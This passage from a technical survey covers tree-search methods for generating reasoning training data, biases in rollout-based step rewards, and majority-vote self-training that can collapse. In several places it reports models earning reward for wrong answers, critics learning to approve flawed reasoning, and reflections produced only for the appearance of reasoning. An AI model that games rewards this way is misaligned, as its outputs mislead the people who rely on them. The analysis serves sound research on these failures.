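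These rules improved accuracy only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 83.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks with the rules, and 83.3% with either ordinary MCTS or majority voting. A version that used a process reward model to choose the steps reached 87.1%. It drops most of the rules, including the one that requires reflection, so that rule cannot explain its higher accuracy.

Tree search can also produce longer solutions if the program keeps the longest correct path in each tree, but direct sampling can do the same by keeping the longest correct sample. If the lengths of correct solutions are normally distributed with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 80, the longest of eight correct solutions averages about 414 tokens.

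Long solutions have more places to go wrong, and a better prompt is less able to fix this than search is. If each step is right with probability 0.9 and the model never recovers from a mistake, a 20-step solution succeeds 12% of the time and a 40-step solution 1.5%. Rejection sampling therefore tends to discard longer attempts. Search can retry a single step, so it should lose fewer long solutions.

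The stopping rule can instead favor shorter solutions. MM-Verify's search stops after collecting a set number of finished solutions. Short solutions need fewer expansions, so the search may reach its quota before it finishes the longer branches.

### Long paths and traces with backtracking

A solution can be long because it has many steps, or because it includes failed attempts and backtracking. The tree below continues the earlier pen example.

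```
Question: Three pens cost $2. What do twelve pens cost?
├── A: Each pen costs $1.50.
│   └── A1: Twelve pens cost 12 × $1.50 = $18.    wrong
└── B: Twelve pens make four groups of three.
    └── B1: Each group costs $2.
        └── B2: Four groups cost 4 × $2 = $8.     right
```

The path B, B1, B2 is a complete solution. Finer steps would make it longer, but it would still go straight to the answer. A trace that includes the failed branch might read:

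> Each pen costs $1.50, so twelve cost $18. Wait, three pens would then cost $4.50, but the question gives $2. Go back to the start. Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs $2, so four cost $8.

Only the second text has the backtracking that Yeo and colleagues require of a long chain-of-thought. MM-Verify saves single root-to-leaf paths. The model may correct itself within a step, but the search does not prompt it to, so longer answers in MM-Verify are weak evidence that a model learns backtracking from its data.

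The tree supplies the steps of the second text but not the sentences that explain the mistake and indicate where to resume. A system that builds such traces must get those sentences from another source.

### Traces written from a rollout-scored tree

*ASTRO* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) began with a search much like MM-Verify's. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct proposed eight next steps at a time and generated 16 rollouts from each. With 32 search iterations, a question could take up to 4,096 rollouts.

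From each tree, the program picks one correct solution and up to two wrong ones with different answers. It writes out a wrong path, returns to the point where the next path branches off, and continues until it reaches the correct answer. At each return it inserts the fixed phrase "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?" and the model writes a sentence about where to resume. The program also adds reflections after promising steps and after the final answer, followed by a statement that the solution seems correct, so that the model doesn't learn to backtrack after every reflection.

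The training set had about 36,000 solutions, which contained 18,693 returns to an intermediate step and 8,168 restarts from the beginning. Restarts don't require a tree, because a program could produce the same structure by joining an incorrect directly sampled solution to a correct one. They made up 30% of all returns, and 52% of returns on questions from the MATH dataset. A tree is more useful for returns to an intermediate step, which made up 81% of returns on the harder questions from an online problem-solving forum.

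Models that already write long reasoning may also favor restarts. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes QwQ, an early reasoning model, starting over with a different solution after a failed attempt instead of branching from one of that attempt's steps. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found a related pattern in a two-player game. The models considered many first moves but fewer replies, and for most models the number of positions considered fell rapidly at greater depths.

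Kim and colleagues also tested whether the failed branches were useful. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on either direct solutions or traces with backtracking, using the same questions, trees and number of examples in both cases.

| Training solutions | Stage | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Fine-tuning | 65.8% | 45.2% | 16.7% |
| With backtracking | Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 51.9% | 13.3% |
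| Direct | After reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 60.5% | 27.1% |
| With backtracking | After reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

This is fairly good evidence that backtracking helps, since both datasets came from the same searches. The exception is AIME after fine-tuning, where the paper's main results give the backtracking model 16.3% instead of 13.3%, which would make the result nearly a tie. The traces with failed branches were presumably longer, so the backtracking model also trained on more text.

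Most of the final length came from reinforcement learning. The model that had trained on backtracking wrote 1,600 to 1,800 tokens per solution at the start of that stage and about 6,000 at the end. Its accuracy and number of backtracks had correlations above 0.8 on all three benchmarks, but both rose as training went on, so the correlation does not show that the extra backtracking improved accuracy.

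### Reflection as a step in the tree

*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes reflection part of the tree. Each node has a role, such as thinking, dividing the task, proposing a hypothesis, double-checking or answering, and most roles have a fixed opening phrase. When a path reaches an answer, a rule-based program checks it and uses the result as the reward, without running several rollouts from each step.

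If the answer is wrong, the path can continue with a reflection node, which begins "Let's check the result. Wait! something is wrong, let's think again." A single path from root to leaf can therefore include a failed attempt and its correction. Qwen2.5-72B writes the thinking steps and Llama-3.1-70B writes the reflections, because a model that corrects its own work may repeat its mistakes.

The program uses the answer key to determine when to start this kind of reflection, but the trained model will have no key. If the text before "Wait!" contains no clue to the mistake, the model can learn to express doubt without learning when doubt is justified. ASTRO's reflections on correct work reduce this problem, but its phrase for expressing doubt is also fixed and does not identify the error.

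Yin and colleagues fine-tuned small models on their data and on Sky-T1, a dataset of solutions written by QwQ.

| Model and training data | MATH | AIME | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 47.0% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sky-T1 | 44.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Marco-o1 v2 | 51.4% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 62.0% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
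| Qwen2.5-7B, Sky-T1 | 61.6% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Marco-o1 v2 | 64.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |

The searched data worked better for these models than the QwQ data did. But the datasets came from different teachers and used different formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Direct samples from the same Qwen and Llama teachers, with the same opening phrases, would have been a better baseline.

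The same study gives a reason not to maximize length. It followed fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one solution over another. This made the Llama model's outputs much longer, and the share of MATH questions for which it gave no answer rose from 5.4% to 31.8%. Yin and colleagues recommend using the longest correct paths for fine-tuning and the shortest for DPO. Using the shortest paths for DPO cut the no-answer rate on English instruction-following from 90.9% to 44.7%, but raised it further on MATH, to 46.4%.

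The two solutions in each DPO pair come from the same tree and can start with the same text, so the program masks the shared tokens. In standard DPO this should make no difference, because the loss depends on the difference between the two solutions' log-probabilities relative to a reference model, and identical opening tokens cancel out. With masking, the score rose from 48.6% to 51.0% on MATH and fell from 10.0% to 8.0% on AIME. These changes may be random variation, or the mask may have affected the fine-tuning loss that the researchers added to DPO.

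### Reflection from a sibling step

Mulberry adds a much shorter detour. Four multimodal models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B, each continue the solution from a selected node to the end. All four then rate the new steps, and the program removes those with a low average score. The rewards therefore come from model judgements rather than the fraction of rollouts that are correct.

To make a reflective solution, the program picks a step in a correct path and finds its lowest-scoring sibling. It inserts the sibling before the original step, with the sentence "The previous reasoning step is wrong and let's rethink it again" between them. In the pen example, it would insert "Each pen costs $1.50" before "Twelve pens make four groups of three." The correction comes after only one step, so these solutions never show the model where a mistake leads. The sibling may also be sound, because the models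 that score it can be wrong.

Huang and colleagues used only 15,000 such solutions, to avoid too many reflections in the training data. Adding them raised accuracy on MathVista from 50.9% to 51.7%, a gain too small to be strong evidence that they help.

### Writing a tree depth-first

A depth-first trace follows one branch to its end, then returns to the most recent untried alternative and continues from there. Shen, Li and colleagues used such traces to train small models on chess puzzles in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They sampled several continuations from a model trained on human games and merged those that began with the same moves into a tree. The trace lists the tree's paths in depth-first order, followed by the solution.

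This method builds a tree from direct samples, without a reward or a selection rule. It works well in chess because two continuations often begin with the same moves. Mathematical solutions rarely begin with exactly the same sentences, so a program would need to recognize steps with the same meaning before it could merge them.

Larger models trained on the traces solved more puzzles at least once in 16 attempts than larger models trained only on the answers, especially among the harder puzzles. The traces seem to have helped these models produce a wider range of correct solutions.

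In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained models to backtrack with an explicit command. Their program explores a tree, checks each action against the rules of the task, and turns failed branches into training examples in which the correct next action is to return to a named earlier node. Returning only one step may leave the model in a branch that cannot succeed, and returning too far discards good work.

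When the trained model gives this command, the program deletes the failed branch from the model's input. This saves space but can lead the model to repeat the mistake, so one version leaves a short summary of what failed. Compared with training on correct paths alone, the method raised the share of problems solved by 17 to 18 percentage points on small Sudoku puzzles, 13 points on Blocksworld and 72.7 points on a maze-like task. The maze result is an extreme case because the model is shown only the exits from its current position and often has to try a route to find out that it fails. All three tasks also have exact rules for checking a move, but there are usually no such rules for checking a written step in mathematics.

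Depth-first traces can be hard to learn from when the failed branches stay in the text. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) found that transformers learned breadth-first traversal reliably but failed at depth-first traversal. The breadth-first traces had a list near the end of the text that showed which node came next, while the depth-first traces scattered the record of visited children throughout. A mathematics trace might therefore be easier to learn from if it briefly restated which approaches had failed each time it backtracked.

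### When the detours teach little

*O1 Replication Journey* (2024), an early attempt to build long solutions from trees, reports that many nodes contributed nothing useful and that the steps after a reflection often did not depend on it. The pen trace has the second fault, because its correct half would read the same if the writer had never tried $1.50 per pen. A better trace would use what the failure revealed, for example by showing that the price applies to three pens and therefore choosing groups of three.

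Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* that many reflections by models that already reason at length are superficial and use computation without improving the answer. Search traces could reinforce this habit if they include dead ends only for the appearance of reasoning. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, training on search traces can generalize better than training on final solutions alone, but imperfect traces make the model waste computation at test time.

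### Measuring variety

Solutions can vary in some respects but not in others. Distinct final answers are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure variety among correct solutions to a question, which all have the same answer. It is more useful for wrong solutions, and ASTRO uses it to avoid repeating a wrong answer within a trace.

Counting distinct methods is closer to what most people mean by variety, but someone has to decide which solutions use the same method. A simple count also gives a method used once as much weight as one used many times. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of solutions that use method *i*, one remedy is the effective number of methods,

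$$M = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

*M* is 2 when five of ten solutions use algebra and five use a diagram, but only 1.22 when nine use algebra and one uses a diagram.

A third measure is the average similarity between pairs of solutions, based on their steps, wording or embeddings. It doesn't require a list of methods, but if it is based on wording, a paraphrase will count as a new solution.

Shared prefixes can make a tree's output look more varied than it is. Suppose a search finds eight correct ten-step solutions that share their first eight steps. The table compares these with eight independently written solutions that use the same method in different words.

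| Measure | Eight from one late branch | Eight independent paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions | 8 | 8 |
| Distinct final answers | 1 | 1 |
| Differently worded steps | 24 | 80 |
| Steps shared by each pair | 80% | 0% |
| Distinct methods | 1 | 1 |

Both sets contain eight solutions, but the first has only as much distinct text as 2.4 complete solutions. The second avoids that repetition, but its solutions all use the same method.

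For many purposes, a better test of useful variety is how many problems a method solves at least once. Suppose that the first half of a solution is sound 40% of the time, that a sound first half leads to a correct answer half the time, and that an unsound one never does. Eight solutions contain 1.6 correct ones on average, whether they are independent or all continue the same randomly chosen first half. But the chance that at least one is correct is 83% if they are independent and only 40% if they share a first half. A rollout-based search can reduce the risk of continuing from an unsound first half by testing several before choosing one.

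### Evidence that search adds variety

Sun and colleagues report none of these measures for MM-Verify. Their mix of question sources makes the dataset more diverse, but doesn't show that search gives more varied solutions to a given question than direct sampling would.

Marco-o1 v2 compares the same trained model with and without tree search on MATH. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 70.8% of the problems at least once with search and 70.2% without it. With 32 attempts, the figures were 82.8% and 79.2%. The second gap is about 18 problems out of 500, so search may add useful variety when there are many attempts. FastMCTS, by contrast, solved almost the same share of AIME problems as rejection sampling when each method produced 25 solutions. Both comparisons match the number of attempts, not the number of tokens, so neither shows which method gives more variety for the same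 computation.

Mulberry's results suggest that using several models may matter more than the tree search itself. On 1,000 geometry questions, GPT-4o answered 58.2% correctly without search. Search found a correct path for 63.8% of the questions with GPT-4o alone and for 80.2% with all four models. Mulberry attributes the improvement to the models' different reasoning, since a search with one model can get stuck among similar poor steps.

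The four-model search also had many more chances to find the answer. It averaged 12.7 iterations with four continuations each, or about 51 continuations per question, while the baseline apparently answered only once. A fairer baseline would sample about 51 complete answers per question directly, divided among the same four models, and count the questions solved at least once.

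## How rollout rewards are biased

A step's reward depends on what the completer writes after it. More rollouts measure the completer's success rate more precisely, but they can't show whether the step itself is right.

### Step value and step correctness

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that labelling steps with rollouts confuses a step's correctness with its value. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues from it, but its value is a forecast of how well one particular model will do from there.

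A wrong step gets a high reward if the completer fixes the mistake or ignores the step and solves the problem another way. In the pen example, one rollout in eight corrected the false price of $1.50 per pen. If a better completer corrected that mistake 60% of the time, the step's value would rise to 0.6, and the step would pass a hard test with eight rollouts 99.9% of the time.

A correct step gets a low reward if the completer rarely reaches the right answer from it. On a calculus problem, setting up the correct integral has a value of 0.2 if the completer evaluates that integral correctly one time in five. If a sibling step contains an easily repaired mistake and has a value of 0.6, the search will rank the flawed step higher.

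Such errors are common on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard estimates with human labels on steps from PRM800K. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, the two agreed on 61.0% of steps, far below the 86% that MATH-SHEPHERD found on school word problems.

Whether rollouts place the first mistake too early or too late depends on how hard the question is for the completer, the model that generates them. *SCAN* tested four completers on 3,400 human-labelled solutions from ProcessBench. On questions that a completer rarely solved, its rollouts tended to place the first mistake too early, because it failed even from sound steps. The stronger Qwen completer's late placements were mostly on questions it usually solved, where it could repair errors. A search with a strong completer is therefore likely to abandon sound steps on hard questions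 and keep unsound ones on easy questions.

### Long rollouts that correct themselves

Long chains of thought raise the rewards of unsound steps, because the completer has more chances to notice and fix a mistake. Yang and colleagues had two models, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, label the steps of the same 1,000 long solutions by hard estimate. Both models had learned to write long reasoning from the same data, but they gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and agreed less often on longer solutions. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, but the rest must come from differences between the completers, since the steps were identical.

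Yang and colleagues also trained one critic on rollout labels and another on a reasoning model's judgements of the same solutions. Each critic then chose among 64 solutions per problem.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Critic trained on rollout labels | Critic trained on judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 51.8% |

The critic trained on Qwen's rollouts was 2.6 points worse than the judge-trained critic on Qwen's solutions and 8.2 points worse on Llama's. This is likely because the rollout labels partly reflected which mistakes Qwen could repair, information that is less useful for judging another model's work.

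### Rewards from guessing

On multiple-choice questions, a completer can also reach the right answer by luck. Suppose it works out the answer from a prefix with probability *s* and otherwise picks one of *m* options at random. The step value is then

$$p = s + \frac{1-s}{m}$$

On a yes/no question, a step that doesn't help (*s* = 0) still has a value of 0.5, so it passes a hard test with eight rollouts 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.5<sup>8</sup> = 0.996). With four options, its value is 0.25 and it passes 90% of the time.

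Guessing distorts the soft estimate less, because *p* still rises with *s*, so better steps still score higher on average. But on a yes/no question, guessing halves the differences between steps' values. Two steps with *s* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.4 have values of 0.8 and 0.7, and telling them apart takes about three times as many rollouts as it would without guessing. In UCT, halving the differences has the same effect as doubling the exploration constant *c*. Reversing the formula to recover *s* from the estimate would undo the effect on *c*, but it would also magnify the noise, so the search would need just as many rollouts.

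Guessing affects a substantial part of MM-Verify's data. FigureQA, a set of yes/no questions about charts, supplies 10,800 (18%) of the 59,772 verifier training examples. Another 34% come from Geometry3K, whose problems have four answer options, so guessing may affect those examples too if the prompts included the options.

Solutions that reach the right answer by guessing also pass the final check against the answer key. If a model works out 20% of yes/no questions and guesses the rest, it gets 60% right, and two-thirds of its right answers are guesses. If the questions have four options instead, half of its right answers are guesses.

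Sun and colleagues discard any GPT-4o check that disagrees with the answer key, which could make this worse. Suppose a solution misreads a chart but reaches the correct answer, "yes", by luck. The training set would then include a check that overlooks the misreading and approves the solution, but not one that catches the misreading and rejects it. This teaches the verifier to write approving explanations of bad reasoning, though it may do little harm if the verifier only has to pick right final answers.

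### Choosing the highest of several estimates

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and this does more harm when most of the candidates are unsound. Suppose a model proposes eight steps, one sound with a value of 0.6 and seven unsound with values of 0.3. With four rollouts per step, the highest of the seven unsound estimates averages 0.62. It exceeds the sound step's estimate 35% of the time and ties with it another 32%. With sixteen rollouts per step, the highest unsound estimate averages only 0.46.

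Returning to a step and running new rollouts corrects a score that was high by luck, as in the worked search. A wrong step keeps its high score, however, if the completer often repairs the mistake, because it will do so just as often in the new rollouts. Repeated visits therefore reduce the noise in a score, but the score still measures how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from that step, rather than whether the step is correct.

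The highest estimates also make poor labels for later training, because the rollouts that led to a step being chosen are too favourable on average. A program that records the value of each chosen step should estimate it from fresh rollouts.

### Critics trained on three kinds of label

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured how much these errors matter by training critics on three kinds of labels. They labeled the steps of 860,000 solutions using rollouts, then labeled the same steps using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. For human labels, they used 264,000 samples from PRM800K. They used ProcessBench to test whether each critic could find the first mistake in a solution. In a second test, each critic chose one of eight solutions to each question, and the table gives the average accuracy of its choices on seven benchmarks.

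| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860K | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860K | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264K | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The critic trained on rollout labels was the worst at finding mistakes but the best at picking answers. The comparison with the model judge's labels is better controlled because both critics trained on the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, which may account for some of their advantage.

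The rollout-trained critic failed mainly on hard problems. On GSM8K's school problems, it had the highest F1 of the three critics, 74.0. On Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8, against 36.1 for the judge-trained critic and 44.3 for the human-trained one. It found the first mistake in only 12% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and wrongly rejected 46% of the sound ones. Both kinds of error in the labels seem to have carried over to the critic.

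Its lead in picking answers was small, and none of the three critics matched a majority vote over the same eight solutions, which scored 66.2%. The test also favours critics that accept bad reasoning, since it counts a solution with a false step as a good choice if the final answer is right. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. A critic trained on MATH-SHEPHERD's rollout labels located the mistake in an average of 3.8% of them, while one trained from the same base model on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

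The test may also have been unfair to rollout labels because Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. A step's value already includes the risk of later mistakes, so multiplying values counts the same risk several times, which wouldn't happen if each score were the probability that one step is correct. For example, a solution with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 gets a product of 0.4, although the right answer is certain by the last step. When Zhang and colleagues used only the last step's score, critics trained on rollout labels did significantly better, while the other critics did worse.

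### What the bias does to the finished solutions

These results are less of a problem for search than for training critics on rollout labels, because search only needs to find prefixes that the completer can finish correctly. If the completer repairs a mistake 60% of the time, a rollout reward of 0.6 is an accurate estimate of how often continuing from that mistake will give the right answer.

The harm is instead to the text that the search keeps. Suppose a solution begins "Each pen costs $1.50" and still ends with the right price of $8 for twelve pens. The model may have noticed the mistake and started again, as in the earlier trace, in which case the solution is a useful example of self-correction. Or it may have written "Twelve pens make four groups of three, so they cost $8" without mentioning the earlier price. Both solutions earn the same reward, but a model trained on the second learns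 to follow a false statement with an unrelated calculation.

The damage could be greater if a weaker model trains on the solutions, because it may learn to make the stronger model's mistakes without being able to correct them as often.

### Repairing the labels

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the rollouts and a model judge place the first mistake at the same step, or both find none. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A critic trained on the filtered solutions was far better at finding mistakes than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The final seven-billion-parameter critic scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped filter its data. Combining the two sources evidently removed errors that the judge would have made alone. It cannot remove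 errors that both make, and it probably discards more of the hard problems, where the two are likely to disagree most.

A judge can also check the finished solutions from a search, which is easier than guiding the search with self-scores. The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of sound solutions and 30% of unsound ones. If 70% of the solutions with right answers are sound, about 88% of those it accepts will be sound. The judge's mistakes do less damage here because the answer key has already removed most of the bad solutions.

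Zhang and colleagues made the hard estimate stricter by requiring more than one, two or up to seven successes in eight rollouts, but the critics got steadily worse as the threshold rose. This suggests that rejecting sound steps did more harm than accepting unsound ones. The result may not apply to yes/no questions, where requiring only one success accepts nearly every step.

*SCAN* tries to reduce the noise without a judge. It first measures the completer's success rate on each question, which it calls self-confidence. For questions with high self-confidence, it accepts solutions with right answers without testing their steps, and it tests only the wrong solutions with rollouts. It also treats the location of the first mistake as approximate, since a strong completer often repairs a mistake until further errors pile up. Steps up to two places before the first step with no successful rollouts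 get the label

$$\hat y = \min\!\left(\frac{\hat p_{\text{soft}}}{\mathrm{SC}},\, 1\right)$$

where SC is the self-confidence. If three of eight rollouts succeed from such a step and the completer usually solves the question 75% of the time, the label is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. The hard estimate would have been 1.

This raised the critic's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1, slightly above the score Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. But part of *SCAN*'s gain comes from leaving out questions that the completer usually fails, which are the ones where search is most useful. Like the similar ratio that Sun, Du and colleagues use, the formula also helps little in choosing between siblings during a search.

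Noise-aware training deals with repaired mistakes more directly by using a language model as a judge to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step under test. If one does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, agreement with human labels on PRM800K rose from 61.0% to 68.2% with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 71.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers then trained a critic on the corrected labels, replaced any label that differed greatly from the critic's prediction, and trained again. The critic's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the repeated training.

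A search could use the same correction to lower the rewards of steps that succeed only through repairs, but a model would have to read every successful rollout. The judge looks for explicit corrections, so it would miss solutions in which the completer ignores a false step without saying so, which make the worst training data. The repeated training also lets a critic that is confidently wrong overwrite a correct label.

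The simplest remedy is a stronger completer, which can finish more of the sound steps but can also repair more of the unsound ones, inflating their rewards. On PRM800K, replacing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 completer with the 32-billion-parameter version raised agreement with human labels only from 61.0% to 63.1%. Larger completers had helped more in MATH-SHEPHERD, perhaps because those older models rarely corrected themselves. The ideal completer for testing correctness would be very good at mathematics but would never correct an earlier step, which would make it a poor choice for writing long chains of thought.

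### Replacing the answer key with a vote

All of these errors occur even when the program has the right answer. When there is no answer key, programs commonly treat the most frequent answer among the rollouts as correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such a consensus comes with "no independent guarantee of correctness".

Suppose 45% of a model's rollouts on a question give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one, and the rest are scattered. A vote among the rollouts will usually pick the wrong answer. The search then compares step A, whose rollouts have the same 45% and 35% shares, with step B, which contains a useful insight and leads to the wrong answer in 40% of rollouts and the right one in 44%. Step B scores higher against the correct answer (0.44 to 0.35), but step A scores higher against the voted answer (0.45 to 0.40),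 so a search that uses the vote favors the step without the insight.

More rollouts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. With 16 rollouts from the question, it wins about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. With 64 it wins about 82% of the time, and with 256 about 96%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for questions with two possible answers. Let *V* be the probability that the vote over *m* rollouts differs from the answer the model gives most often in the long run. If that long-run favourite is right, the vote is wrong with probability *V*. If the favourite is wrong, the vote is wrong with probability 1 − *V*. When the model gives the right answer with probability *ρ*,

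$$V \le e^{-2m\left(\rho - \frac12\right)^2}$$

so *V* falls exponentially as *m* grows, and the vote becomes almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. The analysis fits yes/no sets such as FigureQA well. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, a vote over nine rollouts is right about 27% of the time, and a vote over 33 is right only about 12% of the time.

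### Training on voted answers

Retraining on the voted answer makes it even more common. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the voted answer by 1.5, the shares in the example change as follows.

| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 2 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 3 | 73% | 17% | 10% |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for giving its most likely answer drives the probability of that answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. This training helps if the correct answer starts out as the most likely one, for example with a probability of 45%.

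Votes are right often enough that the method can work very well at first. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on test questions without their answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions, and those that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. The trained model's average accuracy was also higher than the original model's accuracy with voting, so it did more than learn to reproduce the original votes.

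Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the voted answer and so correctly received no reward. In the 45%/35% example, by contrast, only the 20% of rollouts with other answers would get the correct reward.

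The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose 17% of rollouts give the most common answer, which is wrong, and 5% give the right answer. The other 78% correctly get a reward of 0, but the only solutions that earn a 1 are wrong, so training on that question still favours the wrong answer. Most of the benefit presumably comes from questions where the vote is right, and from skills that carry over to other questions. *TTRL* reports that training on one mathematics benchmark also improved accuracy on the others.

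The gains can disappear with longer training on larger datasets. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on voted answers from three collections of mathematics problems. On two of them, its accuracy on separate test questions peaked at about the level reached by training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy reached 75% of that level after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

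When every rollout gives the same answer, majority voting assigns that answer the maximum reward, even if it is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this happening to a model that could still reason. Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and, in another problem, derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both and received full reward.

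*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with several rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, including its confidence in its text. The paper shows that all of these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, so training helps when the model tends to be confident in right answers. The point of collapse depended more on the original model than on the details of the method.

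Training was less likely to collapse on small datasets. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, probably because the model's answers to each question soon all agreed, so it had nothing more to learn from the reward. He et al. found that small datasets could prevent collapse even when all the initial votes were wrong.

### Damage hidden by average accuracy

Average accuracy can rise even as the model gets worse on some questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the *TTRL* procedure with three models and tracked each question separately. The models went from failure to success on only 0.7% of the questions and became less accurate on 21.6%. Most of the overall gain came from more reliable answers to questions the models could already solve. Once the vote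 settled on a wrong answer, it rarely changed back.

The damage was greatest for the weakest model. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 questions and learned 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% and learned 0.4%. But Llama's overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it could no longer answer any of the questions it got worse on, its accuracy would have been at most 46.2%. So either it still answered many of them correctly some of the time, or the 52.1% comes from an earlier point in training.

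### Limiting the drift

Producing a dataset with one round of search is less risky than continual training, because the voted answers don't change as the model learns. Shafayat and colleagues tested something similar by taking all the votes from the original model before training began. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was about the same as when the votes were updated. But the wrong votes remain in the data, and the drift can return if the trained model votes on the answers for another round.

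Choosing easier questions also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO questions whose rollouts agreed most, accuracy kept improving through three passes over the data. This selection doesn't require an answer key, but it again leaves out the questions that most need a search. Another option is to stop training when accuracy peaks, and known answers for one percent of DAPO were enough to find that point.

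Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often the voted answer to a question changes during training. While it changes often, TTRL-Guard reduces the reward and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. In the 45%/35% example, the right answer would qualify. If the vote later settles, TTRL-Guard skips many of the updates on that question. This raised Llama's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% and reduced the share of questions on which it got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

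Other methods use votes more selectively. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the samples to rule out unlikely answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewords the question and uses agreement across the versions. On several Qwen models, this kept accuracy stable where ordinary voting caused a sharp decline. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on a particular phrase, but a model with a misconception may still give the same wrong answer to every version.

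None of these methods can identify a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Wang and colleagues point out that such an answer looks as reliable as a consistent right answer, so their method addresses only the noise from having few rollouts. Detecting the error takes evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check the solutions, which can overturn a common wrong answer. How much this helps depends on what the tool can check. For example, a calculator can confirm that 12 × $1.50 = $18, but it can't detect that the solution used the wrong price for the pens.

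## Training on the data, and the alternatives to search

Sun and colleagues used the solutions they found by search to train a verifier, a model that predicts whether a finished solution's answer is correct. To train a model that generates solutions, they chose a method that needs no search and takes less compute.

### From searched solutions to a verifier

GPT-4o writes a check of each searched solution. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, extracts the solution's final answer so that the program can compare the check's verdict with the answer key. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on only the checks whose verdict agreed with the key.

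In this training, the verifier receives the searched solution as part of its input and learns to write text generated by GPT-4o. No model in the paper learns to write searched solutions, unlike the models trained on FastMCTS and Marco-o1 v2 data.

The filter tests only the verdict, which has two possible values. Suppose GPT-4o works out the correct verdict for 70% of solutions and guesses the rest. Half of the guesses pass, so the program keeps 85% of the checks, and about 18% of those are lucky guesses.

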